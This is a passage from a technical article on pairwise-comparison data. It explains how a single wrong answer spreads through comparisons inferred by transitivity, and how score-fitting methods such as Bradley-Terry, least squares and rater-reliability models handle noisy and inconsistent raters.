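The second row counts changes to single answers, as Slater wanted, and allows ties in the ranking. But many of these changes have nothing to do with transitivity. Whenever two students give conflicting answers about a pair, at least one answer has to change. These conflicts alone require about 2.2 changes per question in the easy set and 5.0 in the hard set. Only the rest must come from contradictions between different pairs, which is less than 0.1 changes per question in the easy set and about 1.5 in the hard set.

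The students' preferences were mostly transitive when the answers differed widely in quality. When the answers were similar, the students disagreed more about single pairs, and their preferences as a group were inconsistent across pairs. In a separate timing test with 20 graduate-level researchers, comparisons took an average of 7.3 minutes in the easy set and 10.4 minutes in the hard set.

### What an overall rate hides about close items

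Hui and Berberich's design shows that a high rate of transitivity may reveal little about close items. Suppose the workers had always judged correctly between documents of different grades, but had tossed a coin between documents of the same grade. Each query has 220 triples, and 208 of them contain at least two grades. None of these 208 could be circular, because a lower-grade document would have to beat a higher-grade one. Only the other 12 triples, each with three documents of the same grade, could be circular, and coin tosses would make three of them circular on average.

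The workers would then have been transitive on 217 of 220 triples, or nearly 99%, which is higher than the 96% they achieved. Yet inferred comparisons between documents of the same grade would have contradicted the direct answers half the time. Hui and Berberich's 96% therefore doesn't show that the workers could order documents within a grade.

The same thing happens without grades if the error rate falls as items lie further apart in the true order, which is called distance-dependent error. Take the eight items from A to H, and suppose that the rater errs on 30% of comparisons between neighbours, on 10% of those between items two steps apart, and never on the others:

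| Triples | Number | Expected circular triads | Share transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neighbours, such as A, B, C | 6 | 0.78 | 87% |
| One gap of one step and one of two, such as A, B, D | 10 | 0.30 | 97% |
| Two gaps of two steps, such as A, C, E | 4 | 0.04 | 99% |
| All others | 36 | 0 | 100% |
| All triples | 56 | 1.12 | 98% |

By the earlier formula, about 6% of all the chains in this table lead to a wrong answer, but among three neighbouring items the figure is 31%. The overall transitivity rate would rise with more items, even though the rater would be no better at telling neighbours apart, because triples of close items would make up a smaller share of the total. It would exceed 99% with twelve items and reach 99.95% with fifty.

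The idea that closeness causes cycles is old. *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments*, a study of questionnaires with 190 pairs each, mentions earlier research that had linked cycles to the psychological or physical distance between items. Carterette and colleagues' data also offer slight support for the idea. In one version of their task, assessors could mark a preference for a page as definite. When one assessor did so, a second preferred the other page only about 15% of the time, compared with 23% after an ordinary preference.

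Amidei proposes checking each rater's transitivity on a sample of the data and, if the rater passes, relying on transitivity for the rest. This only works if the sample includes enough close items. Of the 220 possible triples from twelve items, only ten consist of three neighbours in the true order, so a random sample of twenty triples would contain about one of them. A rater who guessed whenever two items were close could easily pass.

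## How one wrong answer spreads through inferred comparisons

Even a rater who passes a transitivity check will sometimes pick the wrong item, and one such mistake can lead to many wrong cells in a table filled by transitivity.

### Joining two sorted lists

Suppose the rater has correctly sorted the eight items into two lists of four, which fills 12 cells. The researcher then asks the rater to compare the last item of one list with the first item of the other. If the last item wins, everything in its list beats everything in the other, so this one answer fills the remaining 16 cells.

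Maas and colleagues prove that adding one answer to a transitive table of n items fills at most n²/4 cells. The answer "x over y" puts x and everything above it over y and everything below it, so the number of cells filled is at most the product of the two groups' sizes. The groups share no items, so this product is largest when each holds half the items. For fifty items, the maximum is 625 cells.

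The true order is still alphabetical. How many of the 16 cells a wrong answer spoils depends on how the items fall into the two lists:

| First list | Second list | Wrong answer | Wrong cells, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, F, G, H | A, B, C, D | H over A | 16 |
| A, C, E, G | B, D, F, H | G over B | 6 |
| A, B, C, E | D, F, G, H | E over D | 1 |

In the last row, only D and E are out of order, so the other 15 cells are right even though they were inferred from a wrong answer.

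The correct answer to any of these three questions would have filled only one cell. For example, "A over H" implies nothing further, because neither list has anything above A or below H. The wrong answer fills every remaining cell, so the researcher has no reason to ask anything else.

The expected damage depends on which pairs the rater tends to get wrong. If the error rate is 25% for every pair, asking about A and H produces four wrong cells on average, and asking about D and E produces 0.25. The Bradley-Terry rater from earlier, who picks the better of two neighbours with probability 0.6, also has an average error rate of 25% over the 28 pairs. But she makes more errors on pairs that are close together in the ranking, where a wrong answer spreads least. Her error rate is 40% for D and E and about 6% for A and H, so asking about A and H produces 0.9 wrong cells on average, and asking about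 D and E produces 0.4.

If the rater makes one mistake in the line of neighbour questions from A to H, saying "E over D" but getting the other six right, only the cell for D and E is wrong. The 15 inferred cells that depended on that answer stay empty.

### Inserting one item into a list

A common way to add an item to a sorted list is to compare it with the middle item, then with the middle item of the half it belongs in, and so on. This takes three questions for a list of seven items.

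Suppose the list is B to H and the new item is A, which is truly the best. The middle item is E, and the rater wrongly prefers it to A. The procedure then searches for A's place among F, G and H. The rater correctly prefers A to G and then A to F, so A ends up fifth, between E and F. Four cells are now wrong. The rater gave the wrong answer for A against E, and the procedure inferred the wrong results for A against B, C and D from it.

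The two later answers were correct and did not expose the mistake. A question about A and B would have exposed it, but the procedure skips that pair because its order has already been inferred. *Crowdsourcing Pareto-Optimal Object Finding by Pairwise Comparisons* likewise skips the question about x and z once x is known to be preferred to y and y to z. The paper argues that contradictions are rare in practice. But a method that skips every implied pair will produce a transitive table however many mistakes the raters make, so the table isn't evidence that contradictions are rare.

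An error at the first question costs four cells, an error at the second costs two, and an error at the third costs one. With a constant error of 20%, the average is therefore 0.2 × (4 + 2 + 1) = 1.4 wrong cells. Asking about A and each of the seven items separately would also give 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. The difference is in how the errors bunch:

| | Three questions, then inference | Seven separate questions |
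|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong cells | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Chance of no wrong cells | 51% | 21% |
| Chance of four or more wrong cells | 20% | 3% |

This comparison assumes the list of seven was already in the right order, but in a real sort, earlier mistakes may have misplaced items. *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) notes that efficient sorting methods infer most pairs by transitivity and so depend heavily on consistent answers. However, it also proves limits on the damage inconsistent answers can do in one such method.

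### How far to trust one inferred comparison

In these examples we knew the true order. A researcher who has only the answers "A over B" and "B over C" needs the probability that A is truly above C. Suppose that all six orders of the three items are equally likely beforehand, that the two answers are independent, and that each is wrong with probability e. The table shows how likely each order is to produce the two answers:

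| True order | Chance of both answers | With e = 0.2 | Is A above C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (1 − e)² | 0.64 | yes |
| A, C, B | e(1 − e) | 0.16 | yes |
| B, A, C | e(1 − e) | 0.16 | yes |
| B, C, A | e(1 − e) | 0.16 | no |
| C, A, B | e(1 − e) | 0.16 | no |
| C, B, A | e² | 0.04 | no |

The "yes" rows add up to (1 − e)² + 2e(1 − e), which simplifies to 1 − e². All six rows add up to 1 + 2e − 2e². So the inferred comparison is right with probability

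(1 − e²)/(1 + 2e − 2e²)

At e = 0.2, this is 0.96/1.32, or 0.727. Asking about A and C directly would give the right answer with probability 0.80.

The inference does worse because B isn't always between A and C. If the true order is A, C, B, for instance, the chain A > B > C forms only when the rater mistakenly ranks B above C. Whenever B is outside the pair, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. With a constant error rate, either answer is equally likely to be the wrong one, so the inference is right only half the time. When B is between A and C, the inference is right 94% of the time.

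The error rate can also depend on the distance between items. If the rater errs on 25% of comparisons between neighbours and 10% of comparisons between the first and last items, the average is still 20%, because two of the three pairs are neighbours. The "yes" rows become 0.5625, 0.225 and 0.225, and the "no" rows become 0.075, 0.075 and 0.0625. The inferred comparison is right with probability 1.0125/1.225, or 0.827, compared with 0.80 for asking directly about an average pair.

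With the same average error, an inferred comparison can therefore be less or more accurate than a typical asked one. But the A and C at the two ends of a chain are more likely than a typical pair to be far apart, which also makes them easier to compare directly. If the researcher asked about this pair, the answer would also be right with probability 0.827.

The match is exact because error rates of 25% and 10% (odds of 3 to 1 and 9 to 1) fit the Bradley-Terry model, which makes inferred comparisons as reliable as direct ones. In *Reconciling Real Scores with Binary Comparisons*, Ailon calls this match the pivot condition and shows that it holds for every set of three items only if the choice probabilities come from Bradley-Terry scores.

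For three items in random order, whether to prefer inference to a direct question about the same pair comes down to one comparison. Inference is better if the odds of a right answer for the outer pair exceed the square of the odds for neighbours, and worse if they fall short of it:

| Error for neighbours | Error for the outer pair | Inferred comparison right | Direct answer on the same pair right |
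|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.727 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.924 | 0.847 |

Real raters probably make both kinds of error. They find close items harder to compare, and they occasionally press the wrong button. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates such raters for a machine-learning experiment by drawing each answer from the Bradley-Terry model and then flipping it with a fixed probability.

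If a Bradley-Terry rater also has a fixed chance of flipping each answer, asking directly always becomes more favourable relative to inferring, because the flips raise the error rate most on easy comparisons. If the rater in the middle row also flips one answer in ten, her error rates rise to 30% and 18%. The inferred comparison is then right with probability 0.742, compared with 0.753 for a direct answer.

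Some evidence from human raters favours distance-dependent error. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, art experts judged some pairs of paintings twice, and gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. If errors were constant, about 3% to 11% of triples would have been circular. The experts actually violated transitivity on 0.10% to 4.47% of triples. (The comparison is rough, since the experts could also declare ties and each repeated only thirty pairs.)

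Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, compared a model that gives each rater a single error rate with one that lets the rate vary with the pair being compared. When five computer classifiers compared handwritten digits, the more flexible model recovered 79.7% of the true preferences and the simpler one 78.1%, a statistically significant but small difference.

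### Longer chains

One might expect an inferred comparison to become less reliable with every answer added to its chain. The chance that seven answers are all right is only 0.8⁷, or 21%, at a constant error of 20%. But the comparison between the two ends can be right even if some of the links are wrong. With all orders again equally likely beforehand, the figures are:

| Answers in the chain | Chance that the first item is truly above the last |
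|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.727 |
| 3 | 0.716 |
| 7 | 0.717 |

After the second answer, the length of the chain hardly matters. If A beats one item and H loses to a different one, A is probably good and H is probably bad, so A is truly above H with probability 0.70 even when no chain connects them. The answers in the middle of a long chain add little information beyond those two.

When errors are less likely between items that are further apart, a longer chain can make the inferred comparison more accurate. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a 25% error rate for neighbouring items, a chain of three answers gets the comparison between its ends right with probability 0.883, up from 0.827 for a chain of two. Part of the gain comes from the fourth item, which allows wider gaps that are easier to judge.

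The table as a whole is much less reliable than any one cell. Suppose the researcher knows nothing about eight items except seven answers that form a chain, each with a 20% chance of error. The first item truly ranks above the last with probability 0.717, but all 28 cells are right with probability about 1/640.

Designers sometimes try to keep chains short. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the researchers asked about 612 of the 1,225 pairs in each set of fifty paintings. Any two paintings had either been compared directly or both been compared with some third painting. The paper credits this with limiting the spread of error along long chains. But a shared third painting doesn't always support an inference by transitivity, since it may have beaten both paintings or lost to both.

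### What the closure does to a cycle

The closure infers both orders for every pair of items in a cycle, so the number of contradictory pairs grows with the number of items in the cycle. Suppose the correct ranking of eight items runs from A to H. If the rater answers the seven neighbour questions correctly and then picks H over A, the cycle includes all eight items and all 28 pairs are contradictory. The closure does not show which answer to change.

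If the rater's extra answer had been "E over C", only C, D and E would form a cycle. Three cells would be contradictory and the other 25 correct. Because contradictions stay among the items in a cycle, Maas and colleagues can save work by splitting the items into groups in which every item can reach every other, putting the groups in order, and then dealing with the cycles inside each group separately.

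A program that keeps only one entry per cell can hide a contradiction. It may write "A over B" and later replace it with "B over A", so the finished table depends on the order in which it processed the answers.

Researchers have run into the same problem when deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. By transitivity, if x matches y and y matches z, then x matches z. *Leveraging Transitive Relations for Crowdsourced Joins* (2014) treats workers' mistakes as a separate problem and assumes that every answer is correct. *Select Your Questions Wisely* (2017) tested plain transitive closure on answers that contained errors. Even with majority voting on each question, the method's accuracy score stayed below 0.75 out of 1 on every dataset. The paper attributes this to the method's failure to consider conflicting evidence.

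*Fault-Tolerant Entity Resolution with the Crowd* (2015) proposes two safeguards. An answer can be used in a chain only if it has more votes than the opposite answer, and the method can return "unknown" when different chains lead to opposite conclusions. The same policy would suit a comparison table, though it would leave some cells empty.

Keeping the stronger answers, as Maas and colleagues do, usually works but can fail badly. They give an example in which a rater compares each pair of 101 items 11 times. She always ranks the first hundred items in the same order. She prefers the last item, w, to the top item 7 times out of 11, but prefers each of the other 99 items to w 6 times out of 11. The method accepts the 7-to-4 preference before the 6-to-5 preferences, so transitivity puts w above every other item and overrides all 99 preferences against it. Maas and colleagues say that ranking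 w last seems more plausible, but they expect such cases to be rare.

A researcher who finds a cycle at least knows that something is wrong. When A ended up fifth in the list, or when "H over A" joined the two lists, the tables contained no contradiction. The researcher could have found the mistake only by asking about a pair that transitivity had already filled in.

### Why inferred cells are not separate evidence

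Suppose the researcher knows that every item in one list of four is better than every item in the other, but not which list is better. The rater says "D over E", where D is in the first list and E in the second, so all 16 cells now favour the first list. If the answer has a 20% chance of error, the odds that the first list is better are 4 to 1. The 15 inferred cells add no evidence, because they are all right or all wrong along with that answer. Sixteen independent answers favouring the first list, each with the same chance of error, would put the odds at 4¹⁶ to 1, or about four billion to one.

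Inferred cells that share only part of a chain also have correlated errors. If the rater says "A over B", "B over C" and "B over D", the cells for A against C and A against D both depend on her first answer, so both are wrong if A is really the worst of the four.

Counting cells that depend on the same answer separately makes statistical estimates look too precise. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of independent answers, so treating the 16 cells as 16 answers would make the margin a quarter of its proper width. Checking the filled table for circular triads would not reveal the wrong answer, because a table completed by transitivity without a contradiction has none.

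*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) ranks short clips of simulated robot movement by inserting each new clip into a sorted list, then trains a model on every pair that the lists imply. This yields about 11 training pairs per answer. Treating those pairs as independent would make the reported margins of error less than a third as wide as they should be.

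Using the implied pairs can still be worthwhile. When Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the simulated answers at random, robots trained on the implied pairs lost less of their performance than robots trained on separately sampled pairs. But the test measured only how well the robots performed, not whether the model was overconfident. The flips were also independent, which is the easiest kind of error to cope with.

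### Slips, careless raters and steady biases

Random slips are independent, so repeating a question and taking the majority answer removes many of them. If every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, asking about A and B three times and B and C three times raises the probability that the inferred comparison of A and C is right from 0.727 to 0.834. Asking directly about A and C three times would do better, at 0.896. In the Bradley-Terry case, asking about each of the two linking pairs three times raises the probability for the inferred comparison from 0.827 to 0.934.

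Repeating a question helps only if the answer can change. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) distinguishes random errors, which arise when each answer comes from a different member of a group, from persistent errors, which recur each time the question is asked and are natural when one person answers every question. Comparisons with other items can help correct a persistent error, unless the two items are adjacent in the true order. Swapping adjacent items changes only the answer about that pair, so no other comparison can reveal the mistake.

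Careless raters need a different remedy. If a rater answers at random, the majority of three of her answers is also random. Repeating questions can identify her, because her answers will agree only half the time, but the correct answers have to come from other people. Suppose one rater in five answers at random and the rest are always right, so that 10% of answers are wrong. Asking three different people and taking the majority reduces the error rate to 2.8%.

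Gupta and Narayanan simulated six raters who flipped between 5% and 30% of their answers about wine quality. The majority was right on about 96% of pairs, although the raters averaged only 82.5%. Models that also estimated each rater's reliability did slightly better.

When some raters are careless, it is safer to build each chain from one person's answers. With the same mix of one coin-tosser and four perfect raters, an inferred comparison is right with probability 0.864 if both answers come from one randomly chosen person, and 0.839 if each comes from a separately chosen person. Mixing raters makes a chain more likely to include a careless rater's answer.

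A steady bias pushes every answer in the same direction. Suppose a rater always picks the first option shown, and the researcher asks only about neighbours in a list of eight items, always showing the earlier one first. Seven answers then fill in all 28 pairs, and the resulting ranking matches the list order. The table is transitive, and asking every question again gives identical answers. A rater who answered at random would give seven answers that all favoured the earlier item, or all favoured the later one, less than 2% of the time.

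Repeating a question in the same order amplifies a milder bias. If two items are equally good and the rater picks the first one shown 70% of the time, the majority of three answers will favour that item 78% of the time. Showing each item first half the time cancels the bias. It also exposes the rater who always picks the first option, because she will contradict herself on every pair.

The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* chose the painting labelled A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons, depending on the expert. That could reflect a bias toward that label, or A may have been the better painting more often.

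Switching the order of the two items does not correct biases towards the items themselves. If every rater favours longer essays whatever their quality, then repeating questions, adding raters and reversing positions will all give the same answers, and transitivity will extend the preference for length to pairs that nobody compared.

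## Fitting scores to all the answers instead of chaining them

A chain uses only the answers along it. The alternative is to give every item a score and choose the scores that best fit all the answers together. Each contradictory answer then shifts the scores somewhat, and no single answer determines a cell's value.

### A chain of 400 against a direct answer of 33

For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere asked six researchers from effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to compare 15 research works. The works ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. For each pair, the researcher stated a ratio, such as "10 times as valuable". Sempere's tool sorted the works as it asked, in a way that rules out cycles, so each researcher's answers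 could contradict each other only about how much more valuable one work was than another.

One researcher, Misha Yagudin, valued work M at twice L, L at 100 times K, and K at twice J. Multiplying these ratios makes M worth 400 times J, but when he compared M and J directly, he put the ratio at 33.

All four answers agree that M is better than J, but they break the stricter rule that ratios should multiply along a chain. Sempere resolved this by taking the geometric mean of all the paths that run steadily up or down between two works. Here there are two paths, so the result is √(400 × 33), or about 115. This gives the chain as much weight as the direct answer, even though, if every answer contains some error, the chain contains three errors and the direct answer only one.

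Ryan Carey, commenting on Sempere's post, suggested placing the works on a logarithmic scale and minimising the squared errors. Each work i gets a score yᵢ, the logarithm of its value, and the method picks the scores that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ [log aᵢⱼ − (yᵢ − yⱼ)]²

Here aᵢⱼ is the stated ratio of i to j, and the sum runs over all the asked pairs. In Yagudin's case, the chain exceeds the direct answer by a factor of 12.1. The best fit spreads this discrepancy equally over the four answers, so each changes by the fourth root of 12.1, or 1.87:

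| Pair | Stated ratio | Fitted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| M to L | 2 | 1.07 |
| L to K | 100 | 53.6 |
| K to J | 2 | 1.07 |
| M to J | 33 | 61.6 |

The fitted ratio of M to J is therefore about 62, much closer to the direct answer than the 115 from averaging the paths. Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017), in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean*, prove that the fitted ratio is the geometric mean of the ratios from every set of answers just large enough to link all the items. Any three of Yagudin's four answers link the four works, so there are four such sets. The three that include the direct answer give 33 and the one that leaves it out gives 400, so the direct answer gets three times the weight of the indirect path. The geometric mean of 33, 33, 33 and 400 is 62.

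Least squares treats all the answers as equally reliable on the logarithmic scale. That may be wrong here, since Yagudin could well have been surer of "twice as valuable" than of "100 times". The fit still cuts both of his doublings to 7%.

Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent and generally succeeded, but two chains of his comparisons between works H and K gave ratios of 10 and 50,000. The six researchers ranked the works fairly similarly and disagreed mostly about how much more valuable one work was than another. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 126,000), while Leech's spanned 12.6 (a factor of about four trillion). The average span was 7.6. In the comments, Leech defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between the book *Superintelligence* and a wiki stub, arguing that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue over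 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points.

Least squares can reconcile one person's answers, but it doesn't show how to combine answers from people whose scales differ this much. In a plain average of logarithms, Leech's gaps would typically count more than twice as much as Moorhouse's. Some participants were also unsure what "value" meant, and averaging doesn't fix that confusion. Each participant spent only an hour or two on the task, and Sempere thinks more time would have made them more consistent. Still, the results left him more sceptical that even the combined figures were a good best guess.

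### Answers that only name a winner

Most raters say which item is better without saying by how much. A researcher can still fit scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the actual answers most probable. If the answers are independent, their joint probability under the Bradley-Terry model is the product of F(u_winner − u_loser) over every answer.

Suppose a rater compares each pair of three items five times, and her majorities form a cycle:

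| Pair | Her answers | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 of 5 | 57% |
| B over C | 4 of 5 | 57% |
| A over C | 2 of 5 | 63% |

Multiplying the odds along the chain would predict A over C 94% of the time, but she chose A in 40% of her direct answers. The fit gives 63%. At the best fit, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For example, A won six of its ten comparisons, and its expected number of wins is 5 × 0.57 + 5 × 0.63 = 6. So if a researcher has asked about every pair equally often, ranking by fitted score gives the same order as ranking by wins. If some pairs are missing, the fit also adjusts for the strength of each item's opponents.

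Another approach is to look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers, the criterion Slater favoured. This amounts to assuming that every answer has the same probability e of being wrong. If a ranking that contradicts k of the m answers is correct, the probability of getting those answers is eᵏ(1 − e)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. Each further contradiction multiplies this probability by e/(1 − e), whichever pair it concerns. At an error rate of 20%, that factor is one quarter.

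The two methods can disagree about the earlier rater, whose 28 answers differ from the alphabetical ranking only in putting H over A. The fewest-contradictions method keeps the alphabetical ranking. The Bradley-Terry model ranks by wins, so A and B tie for first place with six each, and G and H tie for last. A win for H over A is very improbable if their scores are far apart, so the fit moves them closer together. The alphabetical ranking is better if the rater pressed the wrong button, but if her errors depend on the distance between items, her answer is evidence that A and H are closer than the other answers suggest.

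Counting contradictions also handles the case that Maas and colleagues' method got wrong, in which a narrow preference for w over the top item outweighed 99 even narrower preferences against w. Ranking w last contradicts 502 of the answers that involve it, compared with 598 for ranking it first.

The drawback is that finding the ranking with the fewest contradictions is NP-hard, as Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) note in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. This means no known method is fast for every large set of items. Least squares only requires solving a set of linear equations. A common compromise, used in *Learning Mallows Models with Pairwise Preferences*, is to start from some ranking and move each item up past its neighbour for as long as a majority prefers it. This is quick but can stop at a ranking that isn't the best.

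| Method | Answers needed | Assumption about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on logarithms | Ratios | Equally large for every pair, on a logarithmic scale |
| Bradley-Terry likelihood | Winners | More frequent the closer the items' scores |
| Fewest contradictions | Winners | Equally frequent for every pair |

### What happens when answers are sparse

Suppose a rater compares items A, B, C and D with one another, and E, F, G and H with one another, but never compares items from different groups. Adding 10 to the scores of A, B, C and D leaves the fit to her answers unchanged, so scores from different groups can't be meaningfully compared, even though a program may still print all eight in a single list.

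A connected set of answers can still fail to give finite Bradley-Terry scores. If an item wins every comparison, raising its score always makes the answers more probable, so its best score is infinite, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. The same happens when a group of items never loses to any item outside it. Lester Ford proved the exact condition in 1957, according to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026). If each answer is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, finite, unique scores exist if and only if you can follow arrows from every item to every other.

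Transitive closure breaks down inside a cycle, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit is finite only if every item belongs to one. If a rater puts A over B, B over C and so on down to H, maximum likelihood widens the seven gaps between adjacent scores without limit, which pushes the predicted probability to 1 for all 28 pairs. These predictions are the same as the closure's and just as overconfident.

Even when the scores are finite, the difference between two items' scores can be very uncertain if only a long chain of answers connects them. For least squares, this uncertainty can be calculated by treating each answer as a one-ohm resistor between the two items compared. If the errors are independent and equally large, the variance of a fitted difference is the variance of one answer times the total resistance between the two items. Resistances add up along a chain, and parallel routes lower the total.

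If each answer is a one-ohm resistor, the margin of error for a pair is proportional to the square root of the resistance between its two items. A line of seven answers from A to H has a resistance of 7 ohms, so the margin for A against H is √7, or about 2.6, times as wide as for one direct answer. Yagudin's M and J are linked by one direct answer and by a chain of three others. Together these routes have a resistance of 0.75 ohms, so the three extra answers narrowed the margin for M against J by only 13%.

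Han and colleagues show that resistance also affects the error in the Bradley-Terry model when there are many items. Their upper limit on the error for a pair has one part that grows with the square root of the resistance between the two items, and another that depends on how well the answers connect all the items. The theorem requires the items to be well connected overall, so it doesn't cover items connected in a single line. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) found that when raters compare each chosen pair many times, the relative error grows with the square root of the resistance of the whole network. They also proved that no method can do much better.

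Scores can also fill cells that transitivity has to leave empty. If B and C have each been compared only with A, and B loses 60% of the time while C loses 90% of the time, transitivity cannot order B and C, but a score model ranks B above C. This requires repeated answers, because a single loss each would not separate B from C.

### Priors and shared ranks

The usual remedy for infinite scores is a prior, an assumption about the scores made before any answers come in. *Learning when to rank* (Morel-Balbi and Kirkley, 2025) describes a common prior that treats every probability of beating an average item as equally likely. In the formula, this has the same effect as giving each item one win and one loss against an imaginary average item. These extra results link all the items in both directions, so every score is finite. If the only answer is "A over B", maximum likelihood predicts A over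 B 100% of the time, while the fit with the prior predicts it 74% of the time.

With the seven neighbour answers from A to H, the same prior gives A over H a probability of 82%, but D over E only 50.5%, even though the rater answered "D over E". D and E each have one win and one loss, against opponents close to average, while A only won and H only lost. The closure would have filled in both cells with equal confidence.

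Ranking the items by these scores still puts D above E. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley propose a ranking in which items share a rank unless the answers give enough evidence to separate them. Their prior penalises large numbers of ranks. The algorithm starts with each item in its own rank, repeatedly merges two neighbouring ranks, and keeps the most probable ranking it produced along the way.

In one test on real data, 7,438 international football matches were spread over 2,204 competitors, apparently because the dataset counted each national team as a new competitor every year. The method put all of them in a single rank. When the matches were regrouped under 288 teams, it found six ranks, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model now described the data better. In men's professional tennis, the top 15 players filled three ranks, while over 84% of players shared the lowest. Tournaments eliminate losers,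 so the best players meet often and there is little data on the rest.

A shared rank therefore means that the evidence doesn't separate the items, though they may still differ. In simulations where every player had a different strength, the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking always matched the true order better than the ranking with shared ranks. The ordinary ranking is better for a researcher who must guess every cell, while shared ranks suit one who can leave some empty.

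### Estimating each rater's reliability

So far, every answer has counted equally, whoever gave it. In 2013 Xi Chen, Paul Bennett and colleagues published Crowd-BT, an early extension of the Bradley-Terry model that estimates the items' scores and each rater's reliability together. Reliability estimates are unstable when a rater has given few answers, and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes how Crowd-BT stabilizes them by adding a virtual rater. The paper also describes a later model that multiplies the difference between two items' scores by a number for each rater. A rater with a low number is less accurate on close pairs but still fairly accurate on very easy ones.

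Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume instead that unreliable raters sometimes guess, however easy the pair is. In their model, BBQ, rater r judges properly with probability q and tosses a coin otherwise:

P(r puts A over B) = q × (Bradley-Terry probability) + (1 − q) × ½

The computer alternates between estimating the probability that each answer is a real judgement, given the current scores and reliabilities, and re-estimating the scores and reliabilities with each answer weighted by that probability. Suppose a rater's current q is 0.8. Her answer gets a weight of 0.88 if she picks an item that has a 90% chance of winning under the current scores, and 0.44 if she picks the other item.

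Aczel and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of 28 image-compression models. One group of raters had passed checks of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and screens, and another had not been screened. The test drew new samples of raters 10,000 times and counted how often each method's top model matched the one on a public leaderboard:

| Method | Screened raters | Unscreened raters |
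|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with a prior | 98.9% | 23.6% |
| Crowd-BT | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| BBQ | 99.9% | 61.4% |

Estimating reliability helped a lot with unscreened raters, though screening helped more. Those figures concern only the top item, however, and the rank correlations with the leaderboard were almost the same for all three methods. Among unscreened raters, the correlations imply that BBQ put 92.2% of pairs in the right order and the ordinary model 91.9%, so the gain for someone filling in a whole comparison table would be tiny. With few raters, or few answers from each, BBQ did about as well as the ordinary model because it had too little evidence to tell good raters from bad. Aczel and Theis disclose that they worked for Mabyduck, a company that offers rater evaluation among its services and paid for this data collection.

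All these models estimate a rater's reliability from how well her answers match scores that come mostly from other people, so a careful rater with unusual taste can look like one who guesses. Among unscreened raters, Aczel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between estimated quality and agreement with the final ranking, but the method itself produces part of that correlation. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising emotions, estimates reliability separately for each kind of judgement and warns that these are model estimates, not independent measures of accuracy.

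### Borrowing from other raters' answers

When tastes differ, a researcher may want a separate table for each rater but have only a few answers from each. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring Users' Preferences from Crowdsourced Pairwise Comparisons*, fill the gaps with answers from other raters. They assume that each person's scores are a weighted mixture of a few basic scoring patterns. Handbag buyers, for instance, might differ mainly in how much they care about size, colour and formality. The researchers estimate the patterns from the crowd's answers, so they need a new rater's few answers only to estimate her weights.

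This technique is called matrix completion because it fills in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Yi and colleagues show that, for m items, the number of questions per rater needs to grow only in proportion to r log m if the crowd is large. Sorting the items for one rater alone takes a number of questions proportional to m log m.

In their experiment, 200 online workers each compared 100 random pairs from 500 handbags. Ten female students then compared some pairs and separately chose their 25 favourites. The method predicted each student's top 25 from her own answers and the crowd's:

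| Answers from the student | Favourites found, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 10.1 |

Random guessing would find 1.25 favourites. Transitivity would be almost useless with so few answers, since 30 random comparisons among 500 items let you infer only about one more on average. But an older method that also learns from other raters found nearly as many favourites (4.9, 6.7 and 9.8).

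The workers' answers were also noisy. Eight pairs appeared twice, and only 76 of the 200 workers gave the same answer both times on more than 75% of them. Yi and colleagues call the others spammers, though they admit the word is a stretch. The test is strict, because a worker with an 80% chance of repeating each answer would fail it about half the time.

*Learning Mallows Models with Pairwise Preferences* groups similar raters around a few central rankings. It takes the transitive closure of each rater's answers and considers only complete rankings consistent with those preferences. For a single shared ranking, its simulations suggest that asking more people fewer questions each works about as well as asking fewer people more questions.

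Matrix completion predicts a rater's missing preferences by assuming that she resembles people who answered as she did, whereas transitivity infers them from her own answers by assuming that she is consistent. Matrix completion can therefore be wrong about a perfectly consistent rater whose tastes are rare.

### Misfit, and preferences that really do cycle

Fitted scores always give a ranking, even if the preferences behind them cycle. The evidence of a cycle is the misfit, which is the difference between the answers and what the scores predict. In the earlier example with three items, the rater preferred A to B in 80% of her answers, but the fit predicted 57%. With five answers per pair, a misfit that large would arise by chance roughly 7% of the time. With fifty answers per pair and the same percentages, it would very rarely arise by chance.

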